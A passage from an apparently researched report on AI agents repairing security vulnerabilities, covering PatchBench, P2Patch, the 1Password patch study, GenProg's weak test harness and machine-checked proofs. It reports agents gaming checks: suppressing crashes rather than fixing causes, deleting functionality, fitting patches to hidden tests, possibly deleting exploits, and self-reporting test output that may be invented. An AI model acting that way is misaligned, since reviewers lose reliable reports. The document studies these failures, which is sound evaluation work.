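The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5: it fixed more vulnerabilities, and a larger share of its passing patches were correct. GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex performed similarly. Gemini 3 Pro fixed about as many vulnerabilities as they did, and a somewhat larger share of its passing patches were correct. GitHub's Copilot did slightly better with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex than the agents made by those models' developers.

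An earlier study tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on the same 63 vulnerabilities. Claude Code correctly fixed 33, and about 38% of its passing patches were wrong. In 2026, the best combination correctly fixed about 45 and the weakest about 36, but the weakest combination's passing patches were no more reliable than the older model's.

In all, 145 patches passed every check and were wrong. Some had more than one fault:

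| Fault | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom instead of the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Used the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about the patch | 4 |

Many of the agents misjudged what the program could trust. In a task based on Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, the program sized a memory operation using a length taken from the packet itself. The sender chooses that length, but many patches still relied on it. In a task based on the Java logging library Log4j, many agents allowed remote lookups over certain protocols, while the right fix was to disable the lookups completely.

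Team Atlanta also gave a model several patches that had passed the automatic checks, warned it that some might be wrong, and asked it to pick the right one. Its choices were at least as good overall as the patches from the best single agent in the group, and choosing among three candidates generally worked as well as choosing among more. The team suggests that a patch that only suppresses a crash is easier to recognise next to one that removes the cause.

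### PatchBench and faults far from the crash

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and tried to catch such mistakes automatically. It began with an existing set of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the exploit in 97.3% of them. The developers had fixed 92 of these vulnerabilities outside the functions named in the crash report. In 64% of those 92 cases, Codex edited a function named in the report, and its patch stopped the crash.

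A vulnerability in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows how this happens. Before a Ruby program runs, a compiler translates it into instructions for a virtual machine. The compiler must pack a call's arguments into an array if there are 15 or more, but for one kind of assignment it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine treats a count of 15 as meaning that the arguments are in an array, so it used an ordinary value as an array's address and crashed.

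The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler, while the agent added a check to the virtual machine that the value was an array. The agent's check stops the reported crash, but similar assignments still crash through other routines that read arguments. If the first argument happens to be an array, the check passes, and the virtual machine treats the contents of that array as the whole list of arguments. The program then continues with the wrong data instead of crashing.

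Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from 213 vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. On an older set of vulnerabilities, about a quarter of agents' patches had closely matched the developers' published fixes, perhaps because the models had seen them in training. For PatchBench, the researchers therefore moved each fault into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code.

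They also wrote or corrected a reference fix for every task. Write P\* for the program with that fix. They then generated inputs by fuzzing and divided them into two groups. C contains inputs that trigger the fault in the old program but not in P\*. B contains inputs that cause no memory error in either. The main conditions for a patch are:

> A(P′, x) = 0 for every x in C, and P′(y) = P\*(y) for every y in B.

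The patched program must also run every input in B without a new memory error and pass every project test that P\* passes.

The second condition can catch attacks that only work on the patched program, such as the doubled quotation mark that defeats the quote-deleting fix to `get_order`. Such an input does not trigger the old fault, so it cannot be in C. If the fuzzer produces it, it belongs in B, where comparing the outputs reveals the mistake.

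The table shows six of the 11 agents. OpenHands is an open-source agent framework, and Atlantis and RoboDuck are repair systems from the AI Cyber Challenge.

| Agent | Stopped the original exploit | Also stopped all the variants | Met every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
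| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Ranking agents by exploit replay put some of them in the wrong order. OpenHands stopped far more of the original exploits with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks. The spending limit does not explain the failures, since increasing it from $5 to $25 per task raised Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

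Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original exploit but failed another condition. In 41 of them, it added a local check near the crash that other inputs could bypass. Other agents made more drastic changes. One called Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections.

PatchBench also provides better evidence on whether such tests are too strict. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs, the condition most likely to reject a valid alternative, and found that none correctly fixed the vulnerability. The sample is small and comes from one agent, but it suggests that unfair rejections were rare. The tests were sometimes too lenient as well, since about 7% of the Codex patches that met every condition still left part of the cause in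 place.

These rates apply to faults that are hard to locate, so they are probably worse than the rates for security bugs in general. Measuring them also requires a reference fix, which does not exist when an agent repairs a new vulnerability.

Testing patches against more variants of an exploit can still miss differences that experts notice. Wang, Basque and colleagues (*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, 2026) compared their own repair system, Kumushi, with Codex on 178 vulnerabilities. Exploit replay, existing tests and fuzzed variants of the exploit showed no significant difference between the two. Experts who did not know which system had written which patch then compared patches for the 144 vulnerabilities where both systems had produced a plausible fix. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged 37 pairs equal.

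### When the account of the cause is false

A written explanation can also affect a fix before the fix is written, because an agent usually starts from somebody's account of the bug. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports what happened when that account was wrong. The company tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including the Linux kernel flaw "Copy Fail". Fixing each one required changes in several places.

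In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had the model write a patch in one go, revise it with the help of a validator, or explore freely. They also wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, which differed in style and accuracy. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix, which left 6,080 patches.

| Result | Share of patches |
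|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

When the models were given only verified guidance about the vulnerability and its fix, 31% of their patches were clean fixes. When they were given wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix, 15% were. The models evidently relied on what they were told, even when they could have seen from the code that it was wrong. But even with correct guidance, most patches were not clean fixes.

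The mistakes often resembled the deleted quotation mark. Spring AI, a Java framework, passed text from users to a component that can evaluate expressions and run code. Both models often wrote patches that escaped certain characters in the text first. The right fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. On its research page, 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* classifies fixes that only block the way to a dangerous component as fragile, and reports that 17% of all patches were robust.

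flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile review, casts doubt on these figures because of how the patches were graded. The two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, the graders used the Linux maintainers' first fix as the right answer, although it contained a mistake that the maintainers corrected in the next commit. At least 248 patches contained the same mistake, and the graders flagged it in 24. Shen and colleagues checked every reference fix by hand because developers' fixes can be wrong.

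In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler (2026) summarises an objection from the security company Trail of Bits that the study's setup prevented the models from doing good work. Some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to test, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. Trail of Bits also found that 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the supplied exploit. That figure does not refute the study, because a patch can block the exploit and still be wrong, as many did in PatchBench.

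1Password has since added that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and that it would be useful to test next whether stronger verification changes the results. Anthropic advised the company to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that the study left out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. PatchBench included that model, which did better than GPT-5, but roughly two in five of its exploit-stopping patches still failed.

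The 26% is therefore a weak estimate of how well current agents repair complex vulnerabilities. The finding that wrong guidance does harm is more credible, because grading errors would have to differ greatly between the two groups to produce it. The size of the harm is uncertain because flyingpenguin, also citing the paper, gives 65.0% for correct guidance and 1Password's post gives 31%, though both give about 15% for wrong guidance. Some of the drop also comes from agents following prompts that demanded the wrong fix. A developer who misdiagnoses a bug and asks an agent for a fix based on that diagnosis runs the same risk.

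### How much a passed replay adds

The value of a passed replay depends on who wrote the patch. If every correct fix passes, then:

> P(correct, given that it passed) = P(correct) / P(passed)

If a patch counts as correct when it meets all of PatchBench's conditions, a RoboDuck patch has a 29.6% chance of being correct before the replay and a 63.7% chance after passing it. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance rises only from 59.2% to 60.9%, because nearly all its patches pass. As agents get better at stopping the exploit they were given, a successful replay becomes weaker evidence that the fix is correct.

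A passed replay supports one statement, that the program no longer fails in the observed way on this input. For the machine's fix to `range()`, the missing information was what the call should return. An explanation could supply it in a sentence:

> `range(9.9, '0')` should return numbers, because the manual allows a mixture of numbers and strings. Calls that already worked should give the same result as before.

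A reviewer can check the first sentence against the manual and then run the call. The second sentence helps the reviewer compare the old and new programs, because any other difference in output is now a sign of a mistake. Without such a statement, someone running the machine's fix would see an error message instead of a crash and could easily assume the error was intended.

An explanation of the cause needs its own test, since a false one can lead both the agent and the reviewer to the wrong part of the code. The reviewer can test it by running the unpatched program. Suppose an agent attributes the mruby crash to the compiler failing to pack arguments. If that is true, assigning to an array slice with the same number of arguments should also go wrong, even though the original exploit used a string. The reviewer can run that assignment on the unpatched program to test the diagnosis, then on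 the patched program to test the fix. The check that the agent added to the virtual machine stops the original exploit, but it would fail this second test.

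## P2Patch, new attacks on each fix and independent running of the tests

A reviewer who doubts a fix can invent another input, like the array slice for mruby, and try it on the patched program. P2Patch, a repair system from October 2026, has an AI agent do this after every patch. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues argue in *P2PATCH* (2026) that repair systems often use the same evidence to guide a patch and then to judge it. A patch can then pass by fitting that evidence, and in PVBench about two in five passing patches failed the developers' own tests. OpenAI's Codex Security also tries nearby attacks, but P2Patch keeps each attack that succeeds and requires the final patch to block it.

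### The loop, step by step

P2Patch has two agents, an exploiter that writes attacks and a patcher that edits the program. An ordinary program called the orchestrator runs the attacks and controls the next step. P2Patch starts from a finding, which gives the type of weakness and the relevant lines of code, often with the path an attacker's data takes to reach them.

1. The exploiter turns the finding into a reproducer, e₀. The orchestrator accepts it only if it works on the unpatched program. After three failures, P2Patch stops without a patch.
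2. The patcher changes the program to block e₀. If e₀ still works, the patcher sees the output and can correct the patch, at most twice.
3. The exploiter attacks the patched program, looking for a different exploit of the same weakness.
4. If the orchestrator confirms that the new exploit works, it adds the exploit to the requirements. The patcher must then block both the new exploit and e₀. Steps 3 and 4 can run up to four times.
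5. The orchestrator replays all the exploits from step 3 and rejects the patch if any of them works again.
6. The orchestrator runs the project's own tests. A failure counts against the patch only if the unpatched program passes the same test.

In the experiments, two people then reviewed each patch without knowing which model or setup had produced it.

Write Eᵣ for the set of requirements after r new exploits. Then:

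> Eᵣ = {e₀, e₁, …, eᵣ} and Eᵣ₊₁ = Eᵣ ∪ {eᵣ₊₁}.

P2Patch never removes a requirement, so a patch should not be able to block a new attack by reopening an old one. The published procedure has one small gap, though. If a project test fails in step 6, the patcher may revise the patch again, and the orchestrator then rechecks it against e₀ but not against the later exploits.

For `get_order`, suppose that the patcher starts with the narrowest repair it can find:

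| Program under attack | Attack | Rows returned | Requirements afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old handler | `' OR 1=1 --` | 3 | e₀ |
| First quotation mark deleted | `'' OR 1=1 --` | 3 | e₀, e₁ |
| First two quotation marks deleted | `''' OR 1=1 --` | 3 | e₀, e₁, e₂ |
| Parameter binding | None found | – | e₀, e₁, e₂ |

The patcher could also have ended the loop by deleting every quotation mark. That would stop the injection, but a customer with the order ID `O'Neil-1` still could not find the order. Step 6 would not catch this even if the project had a test for that ID, because the old handler fails on it too. The loop keeps adding attacks without adding requirements for what the program should do for legitimate users.

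### Why an attack needs three possible outcomes

In the basic check, A(P′, e) is 0 whenever the exploit does not succeed on the patched program, even if the exploit never ran. For example, if a patch to `get_order` contains a typo that prevents Python from loading the file, the exploit script returns no orders and the patch appears to work.

P2Patch separates these cases:

> EXEC(P, e) ∈ {reproduced, blocked, inconclusive}.

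"Reproduced" means that the exploit ran and had its harmful effect. "Blocked" means that it ran without that effect. Any other outcome, such as a timeout, a failed build or a missing test file, is inconclusive. The exploiter can't add an inconclusive result to the requirements, and the patcher can't count it as a success. The fabricated SQLite advisories would have failed at step 1, since none of the six proofs of concept that Berger ran had any harmful effect.

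The patcher could also cheat by deleting or rewriting the exploit, and the exploiter could cheat by weakening the program to make an attack easy. The orchestrator therefore saves a copy of the files that each agent must not edit and undoes any changes to them.

### A path check that lasted nine and a half years

Iranmanesh and colleagues use plexus-utils, a Java library common in the ecosystem around the build tool Maven, to illustrate the problem. When unpacking an archive, the library originally wrote each entry to whatever path its name specified, so an entry called `../escape.txt` ended up outside the target directory. In 2016 the developers added a check that the full path of the new file starts with the full path of the target directory.

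Java's `startsWith` compares characters and takes no account of where a directory name ends. The invented check on `/data/out` in the discussion of Iannone's experiment had the same flaw, but this one was in released software:

| Archive entry | Resulting path | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | allows | allows |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | rejects | rejects |
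| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | allows | rejects |

The 2025 fix converts both paths to a standard form and adds a separator to the end of the target path. The new file's path must then start with `/tmp/x/target/`, which rules out `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. By then somebody had independently rediscovered the gap, and it had its own identifier, CVE-2025-67030.

The 2016 developers understood the weakness and put the check in the right place. Their fix would have passed a test that replayed `../escape.txt` or used any longer chain of `../` that led above the target directory. A written claim that no entry could now land outside the target directory would have been false but more useful than these tests, because a reviewer might have checked it with a similarly named directory.

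The example is better evidence about human fixes than about P2Patch, because in the experiments an agent that wrote a single patch without any loop also closed the gap for this vulnerability.

### Results on 101 vulnerabilities

The researchers tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++ projects. The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The agents could not search the web and did not receive the CVE number or the official fix, though the model may have seen some of the fixes in training.

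In 41 of the 101 runs, the exploiter broke a patch that had already blocked e₀. It found 68 such exploits in all, and its success rate did not fall as the patches improved:

| Round | Runs that reached it | Runs where the exploiter succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% |

The last two percentages come from very few runs. Four runs ended with a successful attack in the last permitted round, so more rounds might have found more exploits. The orchestrator rejects only exact repeats of an earlier attack, so some of the 68 may be the same attack in a different encoding. Such duplicates would hardly matter to a reviewer, because a patch that an attacker can defeat by re-encoding the input still needs more work.

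The exploits from the loop can't measure how good the final patches are, because the patcher has seen them. The researchers therefore wrote 390 held-out attacks by hand. Of these, 324 work on the vulnerable program but fail after the official fix, and the other 66 still work after it. Coverage is the share of conclusive held-out attacks that a patch blocks, averaged over the vulnerabilities. A system scores zero on any vulnerability for which it produced no accepted patch.

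| Method | Attacks the official fix stops (101 vulnerabilities) | Attacks the official fix misses (40 vulnerabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass from the finding | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a reproducer to block | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With new attacks on each patch as well | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from attacking the patches. This step produced a statistically significant gain for both sets of attacks and did not lower coverage for any vulnerability. The gain from having a reproducer was not significant, partly because P2Patch delivers nothing if it cannot make the finding reproducible. This happened twice. Human reviewers rejected the patch in a third case, and all three cases scored zero.

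The methods rarely differed, which the average does not show. On the attacks that the official fix stops, P2Patch did better than the single pass for 17 vulnerabilities, worse for three and equally well for 81. P2Patch cost $2.09 per vulnerability, against $0.45 for the single pass, and typically took about 26 minutes. Most of the extra coverage came from the first two rounds of attacks, and the fourth added none. The researchers did not test how well several single passes would do for the same money.

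The researchers also ran the full loop with three other models. GLM 5.2 did best, with coverage of 92.1% and 79.5% at a cost of $2.43. They did not run GLM 5.2 without the loop, so it is unclear how much a better model gains from it. GPT-5.6-luna left 35 vulnerabilities unrepaired. For 26 of these, it finished a patch, but the human reviewers rejected it for faults such as unintended changes to functions or weakened security checks.

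Older repair systems did much worse when the researchers ran them with Haiku 4.5. LoopRepair, which checks its patches against a single crashing input, reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Only 10 of those patches blocked every held-out attack that the official fix blocks.

The 66 attacks that official fixes missed are also a warning about using such fixes as the standard for a correct patch. The researchers could trace 23 of the underlying gaps through the projects' later history. Developers had since closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years. The other nine were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects. Some of these may be harmless in practice, because an attacker may not be able to reach the code.

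### What "no exploit found" means

The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if a round produces no confirmed exploit. A result of "no exploit found" therefore means only that one agent found none within a limited budget, and the fix may still be exploitable.

In Hutool, another Java library, the exploiter found no attack that got past an incomplete patch. The reproducer had covered one way of writing files outside the target directory, so the patcher repaired only that one. The patch blocked one of the five held-out attacks that the official fix stops, while the patch from the single pass blocked four. Overall, 22 of the 98 accepted patches failed to block at least one attack that the official fix stops.

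How much a failed search should reassure a reviewer depends on how good the exploiter is. Let c be the share of patches that were correct before the search, and d the chance that the exploiter finds a hole in a wrong patch. If it never succeeds against a correct patch, the formula for a passed replay becomes:

> P(correct, given that none was found) = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − d)).

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of patches are correct before the exploiter searches for holes. If it finds a hole in half of the wrong ones, a patch that survives has a 75% chance of being correct. If it finds a hole in nine out of ten, the chance is 94%. For a new vulnerability, nobody knows the share of wrong patches the exploiter would catch, but a record of the model, the number of attempts and the attacks it tried would help a reviewer guess. The reviewer also has the exploits accumulated during the run,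 which the project could keep as regression tests.

### When the agent reports its own result

In P2Patch, neither agent can declare that a patch works. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, describe a system from IBM Research with a similar check but a different arrangement for running it. BugStone-E2E turns old security fixes into rules, searches other programs for the same mistakes, and tries to make each suspected bug happen. If it gets a working proof of concept, an agent writes a patch and tests it in both directions. The exploit must work on the original program, fail on the patched one and work again after the agent removes the patch:

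> A(P, e) = 1, then A(P′, e) = 0, then A(P, e) = 1 again.

The last condition guards against a change in the test environment. If the database behind `get_order` shuts down just as the agent applies the patch, the exploit stops working, but it still fails after the agent removes the patch.

Wu and colleagues also expect this test to prevent a broken build from passing as a fix, but it does so only if something other than the patch broke the build. A patch with a typo that breaks the build would pass, because the exploit fails with the typo and works again without it. P2Patch would record an inconclusive result for the patched program and reject the patch.

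All 23 patches in the experiment passed the two-way test. They were small, with a median of eight changed lines. But the researchers disclose that the result is the agent's "own transcribed runtime output" and that they did not rerun the tests. Until someone reruns the exploits, the result is only a written claim by the agent that wrote the patches. AutoSD's experiments showed that a model can invent convincing debugger output, and it could invent exploit output in the same way.

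Eleven of the 23 patches were for OpenAI's Python library, the only independent third-party code in the experiment, and each began from a reproducible proof of concept. But the paper's summary of its scans lists 34 findings in that library and no runtime evidence for any of them. The figures may come from different runs, and a rerun could help settle the discrepancy. The other 12 patches were for two small exercise programs, and Wu and colleagues present this part of their work as a prototype.

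### Tests that ran and still accepted wrong fixes

An independent program that runs the tests can also give the wrong answer if it checks the wrong thing. Much of the early research on automated repair depended on GenProg, a tool that changes a program until it passes the tests. GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches, along with patches from two related tools, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

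| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Reported fixes where no examined patch gave the right output on the tool's own tests | Defects correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 37 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 14 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The fault was in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results. For some programs, the harness checked only that the patched program exited with code 0, which normally means success, and did not check what it printed. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy.

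A harness like that would accept this version of `get_order`:

```python
def get_order(cursor, order_id):
    return []
```

It stops the injection and ends normally, but never finds an order. Most of GenProg's patches were of this kind. Of the 110 that did give the right output on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, and some of the tools' patches introduced new security holes. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that can do little except remove functionality. It correctly fixed three defects, at least as many as each of the other tools. When they reran GenProg with corrected scripts and additional tests on the defects it had got wrong, it produced no patches.

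In an earlier experiment, developers could maintain some of GenProg's patches with less effort than patches written by humans. Qi and colleagues note that the experiment does not indicate whether any participant noticed that the patches were wrong. A patch that deletes a few lines is easy to read, and readability was a large part of what Iannone's participants said they valued.

This re-examination was possible because GenProg's developers had published their patches and test setup. Qi and colleagues also wanted to study another tool, PAR, but could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests.

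### What a test record should contain

The statement "all tests passed" leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to know. In November 2026, Wu, Feng and colleagues, who are not connected with BugStone-E2E, proposed a format for recording the rest. Their paper, *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, analyses 33 studies and benchmarks and identifies five kinds of information to record. The last column of the table shows an invented record for the fix that deletes one quotation mark.

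| Kind of information | What to record | Example for `get_order` |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and exposure of tests | Who wrote each test and when, and what the agent saw of the tests and their results | The agent wrote the injection test after the patch and saw every result |
| Behaviour covered | Which inputs, functions and properties the tests check | One injection string and two ordinary lookups |
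| Source of expected results | Whether they come from a specification, a reference fix or the agent | The agent's reading of the bug report |
| Execution | Versions of the code and its dependencies, test harness, tests run, skips, errors, timeouts and repeats | Commit and database version, three tests run, none skipped, full log attached |
| Final judgement | Who decided, on what grounds, and which cases remain open | Nobody has decided how to treat IDs with a quotation mark |

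A reviewer could see from the third column that no test was independent of the agent, although all three passed. This would help the reviewer decide where to look for the hole but would not reveal it.

The record of what the agent saw can be subtle. Wu and colleagues count a test as visible even if the agent never reads it, as long as the agent learns whether each attempt passed. An agent that can try repeatedly may fit its patch to a hidden test in this way. They describe an experiment in which models fixed 449 programming issues and had access to machine-written tests:

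| Model and stage | Patches that passed the visible tests | Of those, patches that failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patches | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first patches | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision increased the number of patches that passed all the tests, from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But it also made passing the visible tests a slightly weaker sign that a patch was right. A reviewer who knows only that the visible tests passed can't tell how many attempts the agent needed, so the record should include that number.

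Execution records matter because test harnesses are still unreliable. GenProg's setup for PHP used the patched version of PHP in judging that version's own tests. More recently, researchers corrected the software that reads test logs for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of programming issues, and this alone changed the result for 79 patches. Other people can find such mistakes from full logs but not from a count of passes.

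The final judgement needs its own entry because a difference between two versions does not always show which one is wrong. In another study that Wu and colleagues discuss, researchers found inputs on which machine-written patches behaved differently from the official fixes. They inspected 77 of these patches, judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Recording all 77 as failures would have made the evidence look much clearer than it was.

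The format is a proposal, and Wu and colleagues have not tested whether it helps reviewers or how consistently people would fill it in. The format gives no overall score, which seems right because many carefully logged tests do not make up for expected results based on the agent's misunderstanding.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Unlike a set of tests, a formal proof can cover every input of a certain kind. A small program called a proof checker can confirm each step, so the reviewer does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are a particularly good task for language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

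Formal verification used to take too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives their total length.

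The libraries all come from Google's OSS-Fuzz, where a fuzzer reaches each library through small programs called fuzz tests. It can run such a program billions of times and still try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude's proofs cover all of them up to a certain size. If H is one of these test programs, the theorem has roughly this form:

> For every input x smaller than 64 MB, H(x) ends normally.

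According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a run that ends normally has no crashes or memory-safety errors. If a library crashes on some input, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. Claude therefore had to fix some libraries before it could finish the proofs, and it found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

For a memory bug, a proof like this is much stronger support than exploit replay. Many patches in PatchBench blocked the original exploit but still crashed on a variant, and an agent could not prove the theorem for such a patch. The proof is about the compiled code, so it also covers mistakes the compiler introduces. If a later patch changes that code, someone has to prove the theorem again or show that the old proof still applies.

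The reviewer needs to read the theorem's limits. The proofs cover 239 test programs, but not the parts of a library that those programs never reach. They apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, while most servers and phones use other processors. They hold for a real machine only to the extent that the model matches it. These conditions fit in a paragraph, so a reviewer can understand what Claude proved without reading 180 million lines.

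A more serious limitation is that a program can end normally and still do the wrong thing. The machine-written fix to PHP's `range()` made a valid call produce an error message instead of a crash. The same kind of theorem could be true of that fix if the theorem counts a reported error as a normal ending. The theorem could also be true of the original `get_order`, since an SQL injection does not crash anything.

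To prove that the injection is gone, somebody has to state a different property:

> For all order IDs x and y, the handler sends the same SQL text.

The test with the recording cursor checked this property for one pair of IDs, whereas a proof would cover every pair. Parameter binding satisfies the property, but so does the version that always returns an empty list, because it sends no SQL. The statement must therefore also require that a caller who sends the ID of an existing order receives that order.

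The proof checker can't detect whether somebody forgot the second part, because it only confirms that the proof establishes the stated theorem. The reviewer has to compare the theorem with the project's requirements, and for that needs a written explanation of which behaviour matters, which inputs are legitimate and what the proof assumes. For `get_order`, the explanation would also have to specify whether an unknown ID should produce an empty list or an error, because a developer could write either version and prove that it behaves as stated.
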